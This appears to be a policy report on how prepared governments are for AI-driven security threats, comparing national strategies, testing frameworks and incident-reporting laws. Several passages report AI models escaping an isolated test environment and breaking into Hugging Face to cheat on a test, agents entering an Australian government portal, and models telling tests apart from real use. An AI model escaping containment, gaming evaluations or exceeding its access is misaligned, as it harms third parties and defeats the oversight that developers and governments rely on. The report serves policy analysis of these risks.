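# How ready governments are for AI-driven security threats, and whether they need a standing policy process

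## The threats, and what being ready for them means

AI-driven security threats are dangers to public safety or national security that come from the most capable AI systems. Some arise when people use AI to attack others, and some when an AI system does harmful things that nobody told it to do. The subject became a separate policy field in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England and agreed that misuse, control and cybersecurity were particular risks of the most advanced AI. Since then governments have published strategies, founded institutes to test models and dealt with their first serious incidents. People who work on the problem disagree about whether this makes governments ready and whether the work needs a permanent policy process.

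### Frontier AI and AI agents

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from drafting a letter to finding a flaw in a bank's software. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report from the China-led World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), defines the frontier by what a model can do and sets no threshold for its size or the computing power behind it. As models improve, one that was at the frontier in January can be ordinary by December.

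An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human supervision. Software connects a model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose the next action, until the task is complete or the model stops trying. A chatbot could explain to an attacker how to break into a computer system, but an agent could try to break into many systems itself.

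### Four threats

Cyberattack is the threat with the most evidence behind it. Defenders have to cover every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term, because it can speed up their reconnaissance and search for flaws, while defenders must still coordinate several teams and install repairs without breaking anything. In October 2026 attackers compromised the European Commission, reportedly with Artex, a program that lets AI agents run the kind of hacking tools security testers use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that such programs work faster than humans attacking without them, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy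 and so easy to detect, at least for now.

The fear with biological weapons is that a model could teach a would-be attacker the know-how they lack. The best example comes from testing rather than an attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies added extra safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give this help. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and hands-on experience, which a model does not supply.

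Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. In July 2026 the US developer OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on the test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, notes that OpenAI seems not to have known about the break-in for roughly a week. The incident fits the first half of the definition better than the second, because nobody was overseeing what the models did, but people contained the damage once they noticed it. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, according to Martin (2026)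 in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

The last threat is theft of a model from its developer. A thief would want the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. They fit in files, and whoever copies the files can run the model on rented or private machines, remove its safeguards and avoid the developer's monitoring. In 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers only, somebody posted the weights on a public message board. The model was weak by today's standards and was leaked rather than stolen by an intruder, but Meta had no way to recall the copies. Theft matters to the other three threats because it can suddenly make a guarded model available without its safeguards.

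### Why governments find these threats hard

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of firms, with the US government trying to catch up. These firms also have internal models that outsiders have never seen, which as of early 2026 were about two months ahead of the public ones. CNAS found no US government oversight of what those internal models could do. Qiao and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell from company statements whether a promised safeguard is in place. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) examined one incident in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* and concluded that even the developers do not know the full extent of the risks.

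What models can do also changes within months, too quickly for a department that reviews its plans once a year to keep up. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months, not years. On 3 November experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. A week after that, two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built, which the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026).

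Methods for measuring AI's abilities also lag behind. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber abilities, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

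AI security threats also cross borders. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal holding Medicare data, and that the company took months to disclose it. An American company therefore held the facts about harm in Australia. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, makes the general point that most attempts to control AI apply only nationally.

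Within a single country, responsibility is split between departments. When the British government announced new defences against AI risks in October 2026, the press release came from four bodies, including the Cabinet Office, AISI and the NCSC (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). Governments usually assign crises by type of hazard, so that one department leads on floods and another on disease. An AI agent that breaks into a health database could be a cyber incident, a privacy breach, a product safety failure and a diplomatic problem with the country where its developer is based, so it may be unclear which department should lead. PM&C found that Australia's procedures worked well for malicious hacking but had not been designed to recognise this newer kind of incident.

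### Five tasks of readiness

Readiness is easier to judge when broken down into tasks. A government has to know what AI models can do, prevent harm, protect essential services, respond to incidents and learn from them afterwards. CNAS has a shorter list for the United States: situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response, which includes a mechanism for learning lessons. Protecting hospitals and power grids should be listed separately, because different people do that work and it takes years.

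Qiao and colleagues give a rough idea of countries' progress. They rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026 and excluding military uses. Their figures count the arrangements a country has visibly set up, but don't measure whether those arrangements would work in an emergency.

*Knowing what models can do* means testing them, ideally before release, and watching for signs of trouble afterwards. About two-thirds of the 24 countries had "relatively stable" arrangements for monitoring risk signals. Fewer than 40% had them for red teaming (specialists deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and related safety audits. Following news of incidents costs much less than employing people who can test a model in depth.

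*Preventing harm* covers limits on who may use a dangerous ability, conditions on a model's release, and the developer's security against theft. The assessment found some of the weakest preparation here. Only about one country in five had stable arrangements for mitigating risks and controlling how AI systems are deployed.

*Protecting essential services* assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. It involves familiar work, such as replacing old software and taking systems off the internet where possible. The work is urgent because the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). None of the 22 indicators directly measures how well a water company or a hospital would withstand an attack, so a country could score well on governance and still have fragile services.

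*Responding to an incident* depends on response capabilities, the things a government can do in a crisis, such as detect an intrusion or order a shutdown. ("Capability" can also mean what an AI model can do, and official documents mix the two senses.) Around 40% of the countries had stable arrangements for emergency response, recovery and review, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders.

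*Learning from an incident* requires somebody to report it. Only about a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. People can learn from a near miss without suffering the harm of an actual incident, but near misses are also what a company has least reason to publicise.

### Strategy, review and standing process

Governments can organise these tasks in several ways. One is a national AI strategy, which states a government's aims for AI, the measures it will take and who is responsible for them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is an example. CNAS calls it a solid blueprint that leaves open questions about authority and implementation.

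A policy review is an official assessment, one-off or periodic, of whether existing arrangements are adequate. If a river floods despite its defences, for instance, ministers might ask a panel to find out whether the barriers and warnings were good enough, and the panel would disband after reporting. Australia's rapid review was a policy review.

A standing policy process would be different again. A named agency would have a permanent budget and redraw the flood maps on a fixed timetable, whether or not it had rained. Experts would advise it, and ministers would have to respond to the advice in public. For AI, too, the term means a permanent arrangement with a named owner, a budget, a timetable for review, expert advice and a duty on government to respond, meant to outlast any one government. The duty to respond and the permanence are easy to overlook. An institute that tests models supplies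 expert advice, but it is not yet a standing process if ministers may ignore its findings without explanation or close it after an election.

### The dispute

Some argue that good cybersecurity and existing agencies are enough, and their best evidence comes from security practitioners. In its November assessment, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, as Martin reports. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that the National Academies' experts likewise expect long-term security to depend less on limiting access to AI than on building resilient systems. On this view, a new AI body would divert money and attention from routine repairs that are known to work. But this evidence covers only cyberattacks, and patching software does little against a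 biological weapon. The NCSC also does not argue against specialist AI bodies, and it relied on AISI's test for its December warning.

Others want a dedicated expert body inside government. CNAS wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, to become the federal centre of expertise and the lead agency on AI risks. Supporters argue that companies lack both the national security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage these dangers, and that information from companies is of little use unless someone in government can interpret it. They also hope that better knowledge will spare industry from clumsy regulation. The obvious objection is that such a body depends on companies to decide what to show it and on politicians to fund it. CNAS partly concedes this, since it wants officials to plan for compulsory testing and information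 sharing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

A more demanding position is that Parliament or Congress should establish independent bodies or legal powers by law. A column in the Arizona Daily Star calls for mandatory independent safety tests of the most advanced systems, a requirement that companies report major incidents, and clear authority for agencies to intervene. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) also argues for stronger federal oversight, saying that OpenAI took too little responsibility for its agents' break-in. A law can provide independence or legal powers without the other, though. It can require companies to report to a ministry entirely under political control, or create an independent adviser with no power over anyone.

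Critics of statutory control raise two serious objections. The first is that a law passed on limited evidence may lock in the wrong rule. The second is that restrictions can hurt defenders. The essay on Schneier on Security argues this from the attack on Hugging Face, which could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyse the attack because the companies had limited access to them. The essay also calls all attempts at control futile, including kill switches and research pauses. That seems too strong, since a duty to report incidents, for instance, can be useful even if it doesn't stop the spread of AI.

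Much of the disagreement is about two questions of fact: whether existing agencies can cope with threats other than hacking, and whether voluntary arrangements last after interest fades. Strategy documents show what governments have promised and what they have left out, while scenario and capability assessments show what their agencies would have to handle. Real incidents and the reviews that followed them are the closest thing to a live test, but there have been few so far. Audits can show whether departments did what they said they would. The relevant evidence on expert bodies is the record of testing institutes and advisory panels, especially whether ministers acted on what they were told. Changes of government show which arrangements survive without a statute, and research on voters helps explain why politicians neglect preparation. Other policy fields have decades of experience with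 permanent bodies, but most of those bodies deal with problems that change far more slowly than AI.

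## What national strategies and plans cover, and what they leave out

Governments' own plans are a sensible starting point because if a task appears in none of them, probably nobody is responsible for it. Finding a task in a plan is much weaker evidence that it is being done. Britain had a published strategy for securing government computers from 2022, but in January 2026 ministers admitted that their approach had failed (Martin, *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*). Documents can show what a government intends and who has a legal duty to act, but not whether a hospital would keep running during an attack.

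### Ten things a strategy needs

The American, British, Australian and Chinese texts overlap only in part, and none contains everything. Together with the reporting laws that some governments have passed, they suggest ten elements:

1. *Government access to models*, before release where possible, so that officials need not rely on the developer's account of the dangers.
2. *Security of developers* against intruders and disloyal staff who might steal a model.
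3. *Duties to report incidents and near misses*, with a deadline and a named recipient.
4. *Protection of essential services*, such as hospitals, water companies and banks.
5. *A lead agency and legal powers for emergencies*, including a rule on who may order a company to switch off a model.
6. *Exercises* in which departments and companies rehearse an AI emergency together.
7. *Skilled staff*, and a way to borrow experts at short notice.
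8. *Work with other countries*, since most governments depend on models that foreign companies develop.
9. *Funding* set aside for the work.
10. *A date for revision*, because a plan for AI goes out of date quickly.

A government can hire staff or hold an exercise on its own authority, but it usually needs legislation to make a company hand over a model or report an incident. It is therefore worth checking whether a plan's measures for companies are mandatory or voluntary.

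### The United States

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about speeding up AI development, but a few of its roughly 90 recommended actions concern security. It assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI-related threats, and it called for updates to the government's playbooks for cyber incidents. To reduce the risk of biological weapons, it proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. None of these actions imposed new duties on AI developers.

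Less than a year later, an Anthropic model called Mythos had shifted the emphasis to hacking. Its cyber abilities were so strong that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced it. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, notes that the Treasury had had very little to do with AI policy six months before. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury a leading role, and a national security memorandum known as NSPM-11.

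#### From secret test to early access

The main mechanism in the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins with a classified process for measuring how well an AI model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The order gave three bodies 60 days to develop it: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. They also had to choose a threshold. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".

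The same bodies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies as covered. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners". That limited release may come well before the public one. Officials and the company then choose the trusted partners together. A power company chosen as a partner, for instance, could use the model to find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers have a model as capable.

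Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the wording. The order also leaves out much of what makes frontier AI dangerous. It would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The benchmark also does not measure whether a model tends to evade supervision, though an agent that hacks well is presumably harder to contain. CAISI has a mandate to evaluate both biological and cyber abilities and already has voluntary agreements with the leading developers, but, as Horizon points out, the order gives its parent agency only a consultative role.

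A clause in the order prevents it from being read as authorizing compulsory licensing of AI models. According to the legal journal Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still provides the foundation a compulsory system would need, which is a government test of when a model becomes dangerous. That seems right for hacking, but a company facing a legal ban would want to contest the test, which is difficult if the test is secret.

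#### An unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, though the press has reported some of its contents. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, once a developer has released them. One of Axios's sources said the arrangement relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not care about.

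The secrecy affects other governments too. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, Britain had spent several weeks in talks with developers and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to models.

Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, calls it voluntary "in name only". The best evidence for this comes from June, before the framework existed, when the administration's actions gave companies good reason to volunteer. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models and then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved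 partners, as the trade publication PYMNTS reports. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the resulting ban on foreigners using Fable 5 as chaotic.

The US government can hold up a release using a power that Congress created for other purposes, but in June it had no published rule on when it would do so. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained to Politico of "no preparatory work" and no hiring of the experts such decisions require. Khan worked for the president's opponents, but his complaint fits the order of events, since the controls came before the test.

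#### The Treasury clearinghouse

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Participation is voluntary. AI has made these flaws easy to search for, and without coordination several organisations may scan the same program and send its overworked maintainers the same report. The clearinghouse divides up the scanning, checks that suspected flaws are real, decides which need repair first and coordinates the distribution of patches.

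In July the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, was already receiving and ranking flaws from several industries. The announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many flaws it has helped to repair. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House launches GOLD EAGLE AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a legal commentary for banks, found no explanation of how companies would join, what rules would govern information sharing or how the clearinghouse would protect that information. Protection is important because a central collection of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be a valuable target for theft.

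Gold Eagle also runs on existing legal powers and resources. The order provides no new money, and everything in it depends on what Congress chooses to fund. It tells the budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could pay for AI tools to detect flaws.

#### The national security memorandum

Most of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) concerns the government's own use of AI. It requires the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, buy from several suppliers and make sure the systems are reliable and controllable. Three parts of the memorandum relate to readiness for AI-driven threats.

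To improve developers' security, defence and intelligence agencies have 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, run joint red-teaming exercises, and strengthen the security of data centres. Few companies could arrange this help themselves. The partnerships are the closest that any of the four countries' plans come to a programme against model theft, but a developer with poor security can decline to join.

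The government must start work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts it can call on when needed. Agency heads must also review their AI guidance every year. That yearly review improves on the order, which sets one-off deadlines and no review date.

Emergencies get the least attention. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its instructions. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may fill this gap. The definition covers degraded performance and lost data, including from malfunctions and attacks. It fits an AI system that has stopped working properly better than an agent that competently does something nobody asked it to do.

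Neither directive puts one agency in charge of an AI emergency, and some of the agencies involved are understaffed. Horizon reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, and that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the order's drafting, has only a few dozen employees. Horizon recruits for posts like these, so it has an interest in pointing to shortages, but the staffing figures are hard to dismiss.

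### The United Kingdom

Britain has no single text on AI security, so its position has to be pieced together from several announcements in late 2026. The first was *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). Unusually, it reported a result. Two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories, which store programs' source code, in 18 departments. The total does not show how many of the flaws were serious or how many remain, and the Cabinet Office described them as potential vulnerabilities. Still, the work had moved beyond planning, and Narayan announced an urgent extension.

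Emergency response was at an earlier stage, and in October 2026 Britain did not yet have a finished plan for it. Narayan told Parliament that the government was taking "first steps" and developing plans for how it should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's reason for having a separate plan was that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the ones governments are designed to handle.

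Reporting of near misses was also only under consideration. Narayan suggested adding it to the rules around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the House of Lords. The bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, the firms that run other organisations' computer systems. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. For now, the government is placing stricter legal requirements on private water companies than on its own services. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it will amend the bill to commit itself to reviewing whether those services should come under the new rules.

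Britain compares best on funding. The October Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement on four "guardrails", which other governments have not yet accepted. They include quick reporting of incidents by developers and checks by independent experts.

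#### The National Cyber Action Plan

The UK government published its National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December 2026. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government first promised the plan for the end of 2025, then postponed it in July 2026, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer resigned, and again in November. The delay of about a year matters because the threat changes within months.

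The UK government's plan contains more than 40 measures. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) gives most prominence to banning public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms to hackers. Medium-sized and large businesses will have to report ransomware attacks. The Budget set aside £194 million for the government's side of the work, including £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI to defend the country's networks. Security companies will get a legal defence against prosecution for testing organisations' systems.

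Martin is more critical of the plan. The ransom ban will apply only to "select" infrastructure operators. Ministers had already committed the £2.5 billion they advertised for offensive cyber operations in June. Apart from the ransomware measures, the plan creates no new legal obligations, although the government will consider some, such as making companies report their cyber risks. Ministers warn that they "will not hesitate to intervene further" if voluntary measures fail, but the plan has no test for deciding when they have failed.

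In July ministers wrote personally to every company in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms on the London stock market, asking them to sign a voluntary cyber resilience pledge, but fewer than 15 had signed when it launched. Companies may have had reasons other than indifference, such as caution about making public promises, but a response below 5% gives little reason for confidence in a plan that relies on businesses to act on advice.

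At the launch, Security Minister Dan Jarvis agreed with those who put ordinary cybersecurity first, arguing that AI was exposing old weaknesses that AI guardrails alone would not fix. Measures against loss of control over AI and biological weapons have to come from elsewhere in government.

### Australia and China

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 is mainly an economic document, with safety as one of three goals. The government dropped its earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and decided to rely on existing laws and regulators. The main new safety measure was an A$29.9 million AI Safety Institute to test models, advise regulators and work with similar institutes abroad.

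That arrangement does not require foreign developers to tell Australia about problems. This weakness became clear in 2026, when OpenAI took months to disclose that its agents had entered a government portal. An institute can be expert at testing models and still not know about an incident that only the developer has seen. Relying on existing law is reasonable when the kind of harm is known and a regulator already handles it, and it avoids writing rules for technology that may soon change. It works less well for incidents that no regulator is responsible for detecting.

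China's National Emergency Response Plan, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in February 2025, covers emergencies of every kind, from earthquakes to riots, and lists AI safety alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Officials grade an emergency by severity, and the grade determines which level of government takes charge and how high up it must be reported. AI therefore falls under an existing chain of command, with general arrangements for drills, supplies and revising plans.

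This establishes who is in charge, which the other three countries leave open. But a passing mention of AI does not help a provincial official recognise that an agent has escaped supervision or decide what to shut down. Some of the missing detail is in other Chinese rules. Since 2023, companies have had to put many public chatbots through a security assessment, though the assessment mostly covers what the chatbots may say. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour.

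The table compares the four countries on eight of the ten elements.

| Element | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary, for models that pass a cyber threshold | Voluntary, through AISI | Voluntary, through a new institute | Outside the emergency plan |
| Security of developers | Voluntary partnerships | New cyber rules for data centres | No new duty | Outside the emergency plan |
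| Reporting AI incidents | No federal duty | Under consideration; cyberattacks within 24 hours under the bill | No new duty | General emergency reporting |
| Essential services | Directives for federal systems; voluntary help for others | Legal duties under the bill; advice for most businesses | Existing laws | General emergency duties |
| Emergency lead and powers | Roles split; no power designed for AI | Response plan in preparation | No new powers | General chain of command |
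| Skilled staff | More cyber hiring; reserve of outside experts | More than 100 specialists at AISI | New institute | General emergency staff |
| Other countries | Strategy to share findings on foreign AI with allies | G20 proposals; AISI's help for other governments | Cooperation between institutes | In separate diplomatic plans |
| Funding | Existing resources | £500 million, after an earlier £200 million | A$29.9 million for the institute | General emergency budgets |

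Exercises receive little attention in national strategies and plans. American agencies may run joint attack exercises with willing companies, and the British government asks businesses to rehearse their recovery plans. Both are useful, but neither brings ministers, regulators and an AI developer together to decide what to do about an agent that is spreading through other people's computers. The decisions most likely to go wrong in such a case are also the easiest to practise. They include who calls the developer and who may order a shutdown.

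### Reporting duties in law

Legislators have gone furthest on incident reporting. The European Union, California and New York have all placed reporting duties on AI developers, while the British bill would place one mainly on the organisations that suffer an attack.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
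| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | Serious cyberattacks | 24 hours |

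The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. It includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

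Because OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's duty to report under California's definition would probably have depended on whether the models had deceived the company, and whether that deception had raised the risk of catastrophe enough to qualify. Lawyers could still be disputing both points after the 15-day reporting deadline. A rule that required a report whenever an AI system gained unauthorised access to somebody else's computers would be much easier to apply, but it would also produce more reports of trivial events for someone to review.

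The European duty to report serious incidents doesn't set a deadline in days. Companies that have signed a voluntary code of practice have agreed to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, within five. The Act counts an incident as serious only if harm has occurred, so most near misses fall outside the definition.

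The British approach has a different gap. A hospital can report that its systems have failed, but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible, or whose agent it was. The developer may have records of everything the agent did without knowing that the computer it entered belonged to a hospital. An investigator would want reports from both, and so far none of these laws requires both. They also don't require a developer to inform the government of another country where the harm took place, so New York's 72-hour reporting rule would not alert the Australian government to an incident in Australia.

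### What outsiders would add

Several organisations have proposed ways to fill these gaps. CNAS's plan for CAISI would provide the single lead agency that the American directives lack. The plan's advice to prepare for compulsory testing looks wiser after June 2026, when the administration turned to export controls because it had nothing better ready. The plan does less to protect hospitals and utilities, because a testing centre has little influence over them.

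OpenAI has likewise argued for a larger role for CAISI, and wants a civilian agency rather than the NSA to evaluate models, according to Horizon. The company has an interest in the outcome because it would be one of the main subjects of the tests. It would probably be more comfortable with a standards body that it already deals with, and that cannot punish it, than with an intelligence agency with a secret benchmark. Foreign customers may also dislike buying a product that American spies have inspected. OpenAI's argument may still be right, since a civilian body can more easily publish its methods and cover dangers other than hacking. But because of the company's interest, its support is weak evidence that CAISI would test models rigorously.

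LawAI, a legal research institute, offers the most direct answer to the missing duties. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold, who runs its US policy work, called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for compulsory reporting with a power to investigate serious cases. Arnold also wanted the government to see more of how companies use AI internally, and to define its own response capabilities before the next major incident. Existing laws most often neglect the power to investigate. A company's first report will usually be incomplete, sometimes because the company does not yet understand what its agents did, so someone has to be able to ask for the logs.

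Such powers have drawbacks. Details of unreleased models are commercially valuable and would attract spies, so a government that collects them has to help guard against the same spying it wants developers to prevent. It also needs investigators who can understand the logs, and the developers, CISA and AISI are all trying to hire the few people who can.

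## What scenario and capability assessments show

A plan can cover every task and still give officials little idea of what they would need in an emergency. Serious AI emergencies have been rare, so governments and researchers rely mostly on imagined scenarios. Some assessments rank these scenarios by likelihood and harm, while others work out what a government would have to do in each, without ranking them. Britain uses both approaches and describes its methods publicly, but keeps most of the results private.

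### How a risk register works

A risk register is an official list of threats ranked by likelihood and impact. Britain has a classified one, the National Security Risk Assessment, and a public version, the National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk has a lead department, which describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form the risk could take. The department estimates how much harm the scenario would do and how likely it is within the next two to five years, and expert panels then review the estimates. A department planning for floods can use the scenario to work out how many boats and shelters it would need.

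The method suits floods because hydrologists have long records of river levels. Nobody has comparable records of AI agents escaping from their developers.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, report that the assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The Cabinet Office's range of two to five years suggests that the time limit is looser, at least for some risks. These cut-offs don't fully explain why AI fits the assessment badly, because two years is a long time in AI and many experts' estimates are far above the likelihood cut-off, which is about 0.005% over five years.

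The highest estimates come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if governments and companies took no new precautions, and at 12% with "pragmatic" precautions. Even with those precautions, they rated none of the 24 risks in the study below 5%.

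In these estimates, "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a much lower threshold. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and some had volunteered, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that put the probability of far worse disasters, such as 800 million deaths, at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Even the lowest of those figures is above the British floor.

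The larger problem is that a register needs one agreed estimate for each risk. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of more than 100 American security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), found no agreement on whether people would notice a loss of control before it did serious harm. This is deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on how likely outcomes are or how to model them. A department could defend almost any number it entered, and its ranking of risks would depend on which experts it had asked.

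Britain has largely avoided the problem by classing AI as a chronic risk. When asked in a February 2026 parliamentary question whether the next risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios, Security Minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chronic risks are slow pressures on the country, and the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including biodiversity loss and demographic change. The register published in July 2026 added seven acute risks, among them cyberattacks on water and police systems (Defence Online, 2026). Neither Defence Online nor the Cabinet Office names loss of control among the additions.

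The category matters because departments plan against the worst cases in the register. AI's effect on jobs or public trust may well be chronic, but an agent copying itself onto other people's computers is an acute problem that officials would have to deal with that day.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Even a correct ranking can lead to the wrong preparations. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that arrived was COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading the disease. A plan to find and isolate the sick starts too late if people infect others before they feel ill.

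The government has since changed its approach, partly in response to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that planners had modelled their worst case on influenza, and it now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) includes "disease X", a name for a disease that nobody has identified yet. Officials are also reviewing their method so that they can consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027.

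The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. A government might prepare for foreign spies stealing a model and then face a model that escapes on its own. In both cases, officials would need to find the copies and get the machines running them switched off. But they would start investigating a theft through counter-intelligence, whereas for an escape they would start with the developer's logs, which the government may have no right to see.

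### Planning for response capabilities

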